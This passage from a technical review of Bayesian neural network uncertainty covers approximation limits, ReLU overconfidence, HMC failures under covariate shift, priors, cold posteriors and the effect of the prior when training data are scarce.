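| MAP solution | 5.48 | −260 | −1.12 | −105 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 5.79 | −385 | −0.82 | −100 |
| Variational inference with correlated weights | 3.37 | 2.18 | −1.76 | −9.2 |
| Sampled Laplace | 3.19 | 2.20 | −2.77 | −14.1 |
| Linearised Laplace | 6.40 | −15.7 | −0.82 | −6.5 |

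Both Laplace methods use the same Gaussian over the weights. Sampled Laplace runs the network with weights drawn from this Gaussian. Linearised Laplace replaces the network with an approximation that is linear in the weights around the MAP solution. The variance of the approximation's output is $g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights at the MAP solution and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights.

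A score of −385 corresponds to typical errors of about 28 predicted standard deviations. Mean-field inference was thus no safer in the gap than the MAP solution, which has no epistemic uncertainty, and the problem did not show up on the random split. Linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on the random splits and avoided the worst failures in the gaps, although −15.7 is still a poor score. The energy results vary a lot from one gap to another. On the other seven data sets, mean-field inference and linearised Laplace scored about the same, so a gap does not always cause severe failures.

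### A limit that better training cannot remove

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that some of this loss is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose weights and biases all have independent Gaussian distributions. Let $r$ be a point on the line segment between $p$ and $q$. Then

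$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

if either of these conditions holds:

- The segment passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$ are.
- The segment is parallel to one of the input axes and crosses the plane where that input is zero, and $r$ is closer to this plane than both $p$ and $q$ are.

With a single input, both conditions mean that $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of zero. If they are at −1 and 3, the bound covers only the inputs between −1 and 1.

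For the two training examples at −2 and 2 from the previous section, the exact posterior of the infinitely wide ReLU network has a variance of about 0.01 at each example and 0.35 at $x = 0$. A mean-field network that matches the exact variance at the examples can have a variance of at most 0.02 at $x = 0$, however wide it is.

The proof begins by fixing the weights of the first layer. If $h_i(x)$ is the activation of hidden unit $i$ and $v_i$ is its output weight, the remaining variance is

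$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x) \mid \text{first layer}] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[v_i]\, h_i(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each $h_i(x)^2$ is convex because it is zero where the unit is off and follows a parabola where it is on. The sum is therefore convex too, so it cannot be low at two points and high between them. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms to the sum. These can be negative, which is why the exact posterior is not restricted in this way. Randomness in the first layer adds a second term that is not convex, and Foong and colleagues could bound it only under the two conditions above.

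Monte Carlo dropout is even more restricted. Dropout switches off random hidden units during training. The Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time and treats each reduced network as a posterior sample. If inputs are never dropped, the first layer has no randomness and the second term vanishes. The variance of a network with one hidden layer is then convex over the whole input space, so the variance anywhere on a line segment is at most the larger of the variances at its two endpoints.

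Both theorems cover every distribution that the approximation can represent, so neither a better optimiser nor a different prior can remove the limits they prove. These limits would be harmless if the exact posterior shared them, as it does in Bayesian linear regression. Foong and colleagues tested whether it does for a network of 50 hidden units, using two clusters of points in the plane. HMC and the GP for the infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with markedly more uncertainty midway between the clusters than at the data. The mean-field and dropout networks showed no more uncertainty between the clusters than at them.

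### Does depth bring the uncertainty back?

The limit disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that for any continuous mean function $g$ and any continuous non-negative variance function $h$ on a bounded, closed set of inputs, some mean-field ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate both as closely as desired. The same holds for dropout if the inputs are never dropped.

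Their mean-field construction makes the first two layers almost deterministic. One unit in the second hidden layer computes $g(x)$ up to a constant, and another computes $\sqrt{h(x)}$. The first unit's output weight is fixed at 1, and the second's has mean 0 and variance 1. The output then has mean $g(x)$ and variance $h(x)$, with all the randomness coming from the second unit's output weight.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, proved a stronger result and drew a more hopeful conclusion. They showed that a sufficiently wide mean-field network with two hidden layers can match the whole posterior predictive density at each input, under mild conditions on the density and the activation function. They argue that depth can replace correlations between weights, so practitioners should use deeper networks and keep the mean-field approximation, which takes less compute.

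These theorems match the outputs one input at a time, which matters to anyone using the sampled functions. In the construction of Foong and colleagues, every sample has the form $g(x) + z\sqrt{h(x)}$ with a single random number $z$, so a sample that is above the mean at one input is above it everywhere. Farquhar (2022) explains in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that the stronger proof also needs only one noise variable. A network could therefore have the correct spread at every input while its individual samples look nothing like samples from the exact posterior.

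Training may also fail to find these solutions. Variational inference maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the expected log-likelihood of the training outputs minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior. Foong and colleagues trained networks of increasing depth on the two clusters and compared their standard deviations with those of the corresponding GP at 300 points on a line through both clusters. Mean-field and dropout networks were often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them. Adding layers did not help.

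Their most telling experiment started from weight distributions that already had the desired in-between uncertainty. Maximising the ELBO from there removed that uncertainty, so the problem was not simply that the optimiser had failed to find a good solution.

One possible reason is that uncertainty in the gap does not directly raise the ELBO, because there are no training outputs there, while the nearly deterministic layers in the construction lower it by increasing the KL divergence from the prior. A weight with mean 0 and a standard deviation 100 times smaller than the prior's adds about 4.1 to that divergence, and even a small network has thousands of weights. Farquhar and colleagues warn that their construction may have a very low ELBO and that variational inference might not find it.

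Farquhar and colleagues respond to the pessimistic reading mostly with arguments about scale. The variance bound weakens quickly in higher dimensions because it adds up the variances at the corners of a box around the point. With ten inputs there are 1,024 corners, so the bound allows the variance inside to be up to 1,024 times the average at the corners. The bound also changes if the inputs are shifted or rotated, and it applies to a classifier's raw scores rather than its decisions. Farquhar and colleagues add that the experiments supporting the pessimistic reading used at most 16 inputs, 55 training points and four layers of 50 units.

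They also show a mean-field network with three hidden layers that does have in-between uncertainty, though less than HMC gives. The data are a sine wave with 750 observations on each side of a gap. The result comes from one training run, using a temperature of 65 chosen after they tried a range of values. This temperature shifts the balance between prior and data, and equals 1 in the ordinary ELBO. The example proves that such a network can exist, but it doesn't contradict the experiments with the ordinary ELBO.

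The evidence from larger networks is indirect. Farquhar and colleagues ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 weights and fitted two Gaussians to the main peak of the samples, one with correlations and one without. The two Gaussians differed greatly in networks with one hidden layer and much less in deeper networks, although HMC became less reliable for the deepest ReLU networks. In his thesis, Farquhar examined published HMC samples from an image classifier and a text classifier. Most layers of the text classifier had nearly uncorrelated weights, but some middle and later layers of the image classifier did not.

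Comparisons on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are mixed. One mean-field method had a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy than a method with correlations (0.029 against 0.080). But leaving the correlations out of another method, SWAG, roughly doubled this gap in both networks tested, from 0.020 to 0.046 and from 0.028 to 0.057. The test photographs were of familiar kinds, so these results don't show whether a large mean-field network is uncertain where it has no data.

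A practical test on the naval data set, which has 14 inputs, counts against the optimistic view. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled examples and repeatedly added the label of the example with the highest predictive variance. After 50 rounds the GP's error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 with randomly chosen examples. For mean-field networks with one hidden layer, choosing by uncertainty raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, nearly as bad as always predicting the average. With these networks, the method never selected examples from the clusters nearest the origin, which lie between the others. With four hidden layers the errors were 0.31 and 0.32, so choosing by uncertainty did about as well as choosing at random. The gap closed partly because the error with random examples had doubled.

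For regression with few inputs, a small spread in the predictions of a mean-field or dropout network is weak evidence of nearby training data, at any depth that researchers have checked against the exact posterior. The results for large classifiers don't show whether the same is true of them, because none measures uncertainty in gaps between training data. Farquhar notes that researchers can now compare the predictions of larger networks with HMC samples.

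### Why ReLU networks are so confident far away

Beyond all the data, a ReLU network's behaviour follows from the fact that it is piecewise linear. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and wherever the same units are on, the network is a linear function $Vx + a$. The on/off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider what happens along a ray $\alpha x$ as $\alpha$ grows. The ray cannot return to a convex region once it leaves, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one. From then on, every class score changes linearly with $\alpha$, and the highest score's lead grows without limit unless two classes have identical rows in $V$, which is very unlikely in a trained network. The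 softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives the leading class a probability that approaches 1.

This happens for almost every direction $x$, including directions without training data. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant, only delays it. In RBF networks, by contrast, the hidden units' outputs fade with distance from the training points, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

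### How a Gaussian approximation caps the confidence

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps the confidence of a two-class network below 1. After linearisation, the network's score at $x$ is Gaussian with mean $m(x)$ and variance $v(x)$. Averaging the class probability over this Gaussian gives approximately

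$$p(y = 1 \mid x, D) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, v(x)}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

In the last region along a ray, the mean grows like $m\alpha$ and the standard deviation like $s\alpha$. The fraction inside $\sigma$ approaches

$$\frac{m\alpha}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\, s^2 \alpha^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}}\,\frac{m}{s} \approx 1.6\,\frac{m}{s},$$

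so the limit depends only on the ratio of mean to standard deviation. If they are equal, the confidence levels off at 0.83. If the mean is three times as large, it levels off at 0.99, which is below 1 but not much of a warning.

Far along the ray, each sampled network is almost certain of one class or the other, so the average probability of a class approaches the share of samples that favour it. Confidence is therefore low only when the samples disagree. Likewise, if all five members of a deep ensemble favour the same class far from the data, their average confidence has no cap below 1.

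The result holds even if only the last layer has a Gaussian distribution. The approximation also leaves the trained network's decision boundary unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. But the proof works for any Gaussian with positive variance in every direction, whether or not it resembles the posterior. For a Laplace approximation, confidence falls as the prior variance rises, so the designer partly decides the level of the cap. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance after training, looking for a value that kept confidence high on familiar validation images and low on images of random noise.

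### Driving the confidence down to chance

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining confidence to the finite number of ReLU units. With finitely many units the variance grows with the square of the distance, just fast enough to keep pace with the mean. They add infinitely many further units with kinks at regular intervals outwards from the origin. In one dimension, a unit with its kink at $c$ contributes a variance proportional to $(x - c)^2$ once $x$ has passed $c$, and adding up these contributions gives

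$$\tau^2 \int_0^x (x - c)^2\, dc = \frac{\tau^2 x^3}{3},$$

where $\tau^2$ sets the scale. The mean still grows like $\alpha$, but the standard deviation now grows like $\alpha^{3/2}$, so their ratio goes to zero. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that with $C$ classes the confidence approaches $1/C$, the value for random guessing.

The table shows the confidence of a two-class network whose score has a mean and a standard deviation of $0.5\alpha$. The last column includes the extra variance, with $\tau^2 = 0.01$.

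| Distance $\alpha$ | Single network | Gaussian over weights | With infinite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The extra units need no training. They add almost no variance near the origin, where the designer has centred the data, and do not change the mean, so one can attach them to a finished network. But the added variance depends on distance from the origin rather than from the data. If two clusters lie on opposite sides of the origin, the added variance is smallest in the gap between them, so the basic method does not help with in-between uncertainty.

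The cap is not simply a flaw of the Gaussian approximation. Kristiadi and colleagues note that the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network under the usual prior also has a variance that grows only with the square of the distance, so using the exact posterior of such a network would not guarantee chance-level confidence either.

### What the limits leave open at moderate distances

Most unfamiliar inputs are not a thousand times larger than the training inputs. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues show how much results differ between ordinary OOD images and noise images with every pixel value multiplied by 2,000. They measured AUROC on both, using low confidence as the sign of an OOD input.

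| Training images | OOD images | MAP solution | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers (correlated weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Distant noise | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| Handwritten digits | Distant noise | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.973 |

The Laplace approximation usually makes a very large difference on distant noise and very little on real pictures. An exception is the last-layer approximation on digits, which scored low on the noise, with a mean confidence of 99.9%. The same method worked when the task had only two digits. The proof covers two classes, and the benefit doesn't always carry over to ten. The noise tests also favour the method, since its designers had set the prior variance using unscaled noise.

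To make the infinite-feature method help at moderate distances, Kristiadi and colleagues also placed the extra units on the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar picture may be far from the training pictures even if its pixels are not. They measured the false-positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true-positive rate. Adding the extension to last-layer Laplace reduced this rate from 24.8% to 3.9% for handwritten digits, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Also tuning the method on artificial noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2%, but made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. The guarantee at infinity is the same for both data sets, so it doesn't predict how much the method will help with realistic inputs.

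### Comparisons on shifted images

The results above mostly concern inputs with no correct label or no data nearby. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) benchmarked ordinary networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks on degraded images of familiar objects. The images were rotated or shifted handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, each applied at five strengths.

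Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on normal digits but gave the best probabilities on strongly shifted ones. On photographs, ensembles were the most accurate under shift, and their confidence matched their accuracy best when the distortion was strong. Temperature scaling did well on mildly distorted photographs but got much worse as the distortion increased. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not reproduce the ensembles' advantage, so their greater total size was not the reason for it. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

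This ranking is based on the quality of predictions, and Ovadia and colleagues had no exact posterior to compare the methods with. The ranking doesn't consistently carry over to detecting unfamiliar images. Kristiadi and colleagues found that an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 had a false-positive rate of 51.0%, compared with 38.9% for a single network and 29.8% for last-layer Laplace. When the methods were trained on images of house numbers, the ensemble had the lowest rate, at 11.3%, compared with 17.8% for the single network and 15.7% for last-layer Laplace.

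## Why can averaging over the posterior predict worse on shifted inputs?

The exact posterior leaves some weights random because they had no effect on predictions for the training data. If those weights do affect the prediction for a shifted input, each posterior sample adds its own random error, and the averaged prediction can be worse than the MAP solution's. Two studies from 2021 showed this with HMC, which the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues did not include.

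### An expensive reference posterior

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried to approximate the posterior as closely as possible, however much computation it took. They ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier, using the full training set of 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs at every step. Each sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each, and kept 720 in total. This took more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network.

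The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs and average accuracy over the corruptions that Ovadia and colleagues used. SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) is a sampler that needs less computation because it estimates each step from a small batch of data.

| Method | Ordinary photographs (%) | Corrupted photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 77.0 |
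| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 |
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 |

HMC had the highest accuracy on ordinary photographs and the lowest on corrupted ones. The corruptions lowered its accuracy by 18.7 points and the ensemble's by 11.5. HMC failed most strikingly on the most strongly pixelated photographs. A person could still recognise the objects in them, but HMC got only 44% right, compared with 69% for the MAP solution.

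### More failures, and some exceptions

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, looked for the cause using smaller networks that they could sample many times. For each BNN, they took 90 samples from one HMC chain and compared the averaged prediction with those of a MAP solution and an ensemble of ten networks.

In one test, networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had to classify photographs of house numbers. The convolutional BNN was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP solution and the ensemble, although the three methods were about equally accurate with fully connected networks. Brightening the handwritten digits or adding fog reduced the accuracy of a convolutional BNN with a heavy-tailed Laplace prior to that of random guessing, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

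Averaging did not predict worse on every kind of shift. BNNs did fairly well on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. They also beat the MAP solution when Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels that revealed the correct class in training but not in testing. The convolutional BNN scored 64.3% on this task, the MAP solution 48.6% and the ensemble 73.0%.

### What happens to a weight on an always-black pixel

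The corner pixels in MNIST images are always black, with a value of zero. A hidden unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. For a corner pixel, the product is zero whatever the weight is, so the training data carry no information about that weight.

The lemma of Izmailov and colleagues makes this exact. Let $w$ be a first-layer weight whose input is zero in every training example, and let $u$ stand for all the other weights. If the prior treats $w$ and $u$ as independent, then

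$$p(w, u \mid D) \propto p(D \mid u)\, p(u)\, p(w), \quad\text{so}\quad p(w, u \mid D) = p(u \mid D)\, p(w).$$

The likelihood depends only on $u$, so the posterior of $w$ is the same as its prior. In each posterior sample, $w$ is therefore a random draw from the prior. The MAP solution instead sets $w$ to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior.

Now suppose that 100 formerly black pixels each take the value 0.5 in a noisy test image, and that their weights have a prior standard deviation of 1. They add

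$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} 0.5\, w_i, \qquad \text{with variance } 100 \times 0.5^2 \times 1^2 = 25,$$

to the hidden unit's sum. This is random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The MAP solution adds nothing. With a weight standard deviation of 0.1, as in the MNIST experiments with a Gaussian prior, the noise would be 0.5, but the weights that carry useful information would typically be smaller too.

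Averaging over samples would remove this noise if the network were linear, because positive and negative errors would cancel. A ReLU prevents this by setting negative values to zero. For example, a unit whose sum is −1 without noise outputs 0, but with noise of standard deviation 5, its output averages about 1.5 over the samples. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training.

If an input that used to be zero becomes large enough, it can overwhelm the rest of the image. Izmailov and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the class a posterior sample predicts then depends only on that sample's weights. In the earlier HMC study, when noise of standard deviation 3 was added to MNIST images, an ordinary network was about 60% accurate and a single HMC sample was about 20% accurate.

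### Inputs that always vary together

Deleting inputs that are always zero would not fully solve the problem, because it also arises when inputs are never zero but always vary together. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image. The data then constrain only the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2$, and the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior distribution. If a test image has values of 1 and 0 at those pixels, the hidden unit receives $w_1$, which is half the sum plus half the difference. With prior standard deviations of 1, the half-difference is noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. The MAP solution sets the difference to zero, which removes this noise.

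More generally, suppose that all training inputs satisfy a linear equation $\sum_j c_j x_j = c_0$, with the constants scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with the same variance, then the combination $\sum_j c_j w_j - c_0 b$ has the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior. Izmailov and colleagues prove this by rotating the coordinates so that the constant combination of inputs becomes a single input that is always zero. The rotation doesn't change the prior, so the lemma applies.

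Each filter in a convolutional network processes only a small patch of the image, so the relevant patterns are in how pixels within a patch vary together. Moving a digit sideways leaves the patches mostly unchanged, while random noise breaks nearly all of these patterns. This is consistent with the good results on shifted digits and the poor results on noisy ones.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. This made the averaged prediction of a fully connected BNN much worse but had little effect on the MAP solution. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. These tests all used digits, so it is less certain how much of the failure on pixelated photographs has the same cause.

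### Why ensembles and cruder approximations escape

Every member of a deep ensemble is close to a MAP solution. Weight decay pushes weights that the data don't constrain towards zero, and even without it these weights stay at their initial values, which are usually small. Monte Carlo dropout also starts from a network trained this way.

Mean-field variational inference partly avoids this problem because it can't represent correlated weights. In the example of the two equal pixels, suppose the data determine $w_1 + w_2$ to within 0.1. A mean-field approximation can only match this by making both weights nearly certain, which also reduces the standard deviation of their difference from 1.41 to 0.1. The same limitation that removes in-between uncertainty therefore also removes harmful noise in this example. It doesn't help with a pixel that is always zero in training, because an independent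 Gaussian can match the prior of a single weight exactly.

The accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST fits this account for noise, though it varies a lot between corruptions.

| Test images | MAP (%) | Mean-field (%) | HMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
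| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

Good results from approximate methods under shift are therefore weak evidence about how the exact posterior would perform. For example, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which fine-tunes language models with a distribution over a small set of added weights, had the best accuracy of the methods compared on five of six shifted question sets.

### Priors that take account of the training inputs

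The obvious repair is to change the prior in the directions that the data leave free. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior called EmpCov for the weights of the first layer:

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The prior variance is large in directions where the inputs vary a lot, and only $\epsilon$ in directions where they never vary. For the two equal pixels, the prior therefore keeps the difference between their weights close to zero. EmpCov uses the training inputs but not their labels.

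With this prior, BNNs were about as accurate as deep ensembles in many of the tests, especially on images from other collections. The prior raised a convolutional BNN's accuracy on MNIST with Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but it barely helped with fog or brightness, which change the average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel adds $c$ times the sum of a filter's weights to its output, so Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior that favours filters whose weights sum to zero. This greatly improved accuracy under fog and changed brightness but did not help with Gaussian noise.

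EmpCov also assumes that directions with little variation contain nothing useful. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, consider this reasonable for images but note that an older prior, Zellner's g-prior, instead gives larger weights to low-variance inputs. This makes sense when informative inputs are measured on very different scales.

If this mechanism is right, EmpCov should do little for ensembles, whose members already ignore these directions. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) found this on CIFAR-10, where the prior made ensembles slightly more robust to corruption and slightly less accurate on clean images.

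Changing only the first layer may not be enough, because a hidden unit that outputs zero on all the training data causes the same problem for the weights that follow it. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) suggests priors that also account for linear dependencies inside the network.

### What cold posteriors change

A cold posterior raises the posterior density to a power greater than 1:

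$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1.$$

Lowering the temperature $T$ concentrates the distribution around its peaks. A free weight with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $s$ then has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{T}$. In the example with 100 pixels, a temperature of 0.001 would reduce the noise from 5 to 0.16. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC at this temperature was about as robust to noise on MNIST as ordinary training.

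Cooling is a poor general remedy, though. In the follow-up study, a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but made results worse for brightness and stripes, and it brought no significant average gain on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it clearly reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. Cooling also makes the samples more alike, which removes some of the disagreement that people want from a BNN.

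Florian Wenzel and colleagues had already reported in 2020 that cold posteriors predict better even on ordinary test data, which should not happen if the model is right. Izmailov and colleagues attributed this to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised one sampler's accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation, but reduced it from 86.9% to 85.2% without.

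Later work suggests that augmentation only partly explains the effect. According to the review *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), accounting for augmentation does not entirely remove the effect for some models. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), which studied a network trained on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, cooling made the samples fit the training data better, which raised test accuracy. It also brought the samples closer to a deep ensemble. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that cooling helps when the ordinary posterior underfits, and that a cold posterior is itself an ordinary posterior under a different prior and likelihood. In *Priors Matter* (2025), cooling also improved the performance of game-playing agents.

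### Is the sampler to blame?

These results concern the exact posterior only if HMC sampled it well. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) checked the published HMC samples. The three chains all predicted the same class for 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. Artificial chains made by resampling one chain agreed on more than 94%, so the small number of samples does not seem to explain the difference. The paper concludes that each chain missed part of the posterior.

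The activation function could also be a problem, since *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) argues that HMC works poorly with ReLUs. The smaller networks used ReLUs, but the large one used a smooth activation and failed in much the same way.

Poor sampling may therefore have changed the size of the failures, but it can't fully account for them, because the lemma holds for the exact posterior. Newer samplers do not avoid the problem. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts its chains from trained networks to keep them from getting stuck in improbable regions. The free weights would start near zero, but a correct sampler will eventually spread them out to match the prior.

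Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in new HMC runs on small regression tasks. They sampled some of the weights and fixed the rest at their MAP values. On test data from a gap in the training inputs, sampling more weights first improved the predictions and then made them worse.

### Correcting the inputs instead of the posterior

Wang and Aitchison kept the published HMC samples but changed how the network processes corrupted images. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of similarly corrupted test images and transforms the activity at each layer so that its mean and spatial correlations match those of the training data. If a single feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 in training and 1 in the corrupted batch, ShiftMatch divides its deviations from the batch mean by 10.

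At the highest corruption strength, ShiftMatch raised HMC's accuracy by 24.6 percentage points and the ensemble's by 12.4. HMC had been less accurate than the ensemble at every strength, and afterwards the two were about equal. ShiftMatch did not change the weights, so the HMC samples already contained the information needed to recognise the objects. The main drawback is that ShiftMatch needs a batch of images with the same corruption, which a system that must respond to one unusual image does not have.

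### Did the averaged prediction at least show doubt?

In a linear model, averaging cancels the random contributions from free weights, so the mean prediction stays equal to the MAP prediction while the spread grows. This is also true of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. The 100 pixels would leave the mean unchanged and add a standard deviation of 5, which would clearly show that the prediction is uncertain.

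Networks in which only the last layer is Bayesian come close to this case. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) used the variance from such a layer to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.95 on text, images and wine measurements. When the covariance no longer had to follow the posterior formula, predictions on familiar data improved, but the AUROCs fell to between 0.58 and 0.74.

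For full networks, the HMC average was fairly good at detecting images of unfamiliar classes. Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used low confidence to flag such images. The AUROC was 0.857 for CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects, and 0.881 for house numbers. An ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A specialised detector based on the Mahalanobis distance did better, with 0.882 and 0.991.

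The evidence is weaker for corrupted images of familiar objects, where the accuracy was lost. In the follow-up study, the small BNNs had better log-likelihoods than the MAP solution on average on corrupted photographs, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But they did worse than the MAP solution on both measures for the strongest pixelation and impulse noise, and much worse than ensembles under strong corruption in general. With the large network, HMC's log-likelihood at the highest corruption strength was slightly worse on average than the MAP solution's. Low confidence therefore did not reliably make up for the lost accuracy. Neither measure shows whether the averaged prediction was overconfident or underconfident on a particular image, so it is unclear how many of the errors a confidence threshold would have caught.

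Sharma and colleagues found that the chains disagreed, which suggests that comparing them would have given some warning. But Izmailov and colleagues argue that a model should not become uncertain about a slightly corrupted image that is still easy to recognise. A driver-assistance system that became uncertain about every pedestrian in light fog would fail at its task even if it reported that uncertainty accurately.

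Some recent proposals try to make uncertainty estimates more reliable by letting the prior depend on the test input. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025), this means uncertainty can grow when an input is improbable under the training distribution. *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (2025) uses a similar prior to vary each model's weight in the average from input to input.

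## What changes when there are only a few training examples?

With only a few training examples, the posterior stays close to the prior, so the designer's choice of prior determines much of the prediction and its uncertainty. Approximate methods can also behave oddly. In some experiments, the predictions of large networks differed less from one another when the networks were trained on very little data than when they were trained on more.

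### How much of the estimate comes from the prior?

Suppose we want to estimate a single number $\theta$. The prior is a Gaussian with mean $m_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and each observation equals $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ observations with average $\bar y$, the posterior mean is

$$s\, m_0 + (1 - s)\,\bar y, \qquad s = \frac{1/\sigma_0^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n/\sigma^2},$$

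where $s$ is the prior's share of the estimate. The posterior variance is $s\,\sigma_0^2$. The table uses a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 4 and observations that average 3.

| Observations | Prior's share | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 29% | 2.14 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 4% | 2.88 | 0.04 |

If the designer had chosen a prior variance of 100, the posterior variance after one observation would be 3.85 instead of 0.80. After 100 observations, the two priors give almost the same posterior variance.

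In a neural network, the prior alone determines the posterior along directions in weight space that the data don't constrain. For example, in a linear model with 1,000 weights, 100 training examples leave at least 900 such directions.

The same thing happens with class probabilities. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) works through a two-class problem without inputs. If the prior is equivalent to having seen $\alpha$ examples of each class, and $k$ of $N$ real examples belong to class 1, the estimated probability of class 1 is $(k + \alpha)/(N + 2\alpha)$.

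| $\alpha$ | Estimate after 1 example of class 1 | Its standard deviation | Estimate after 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

With $\alpha = 0$ the estimate is unbiased, but a single example produces complete certainty. A larger $\alpha$ prevents this by biasing the estimate towards 0.5. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* notes more generally that analysts with different priors may draw different conclusions from the same sparse data. Designers with little data therefore try to put real knowledge into the prior, such as rules about outputs or functions learned from a simulator.

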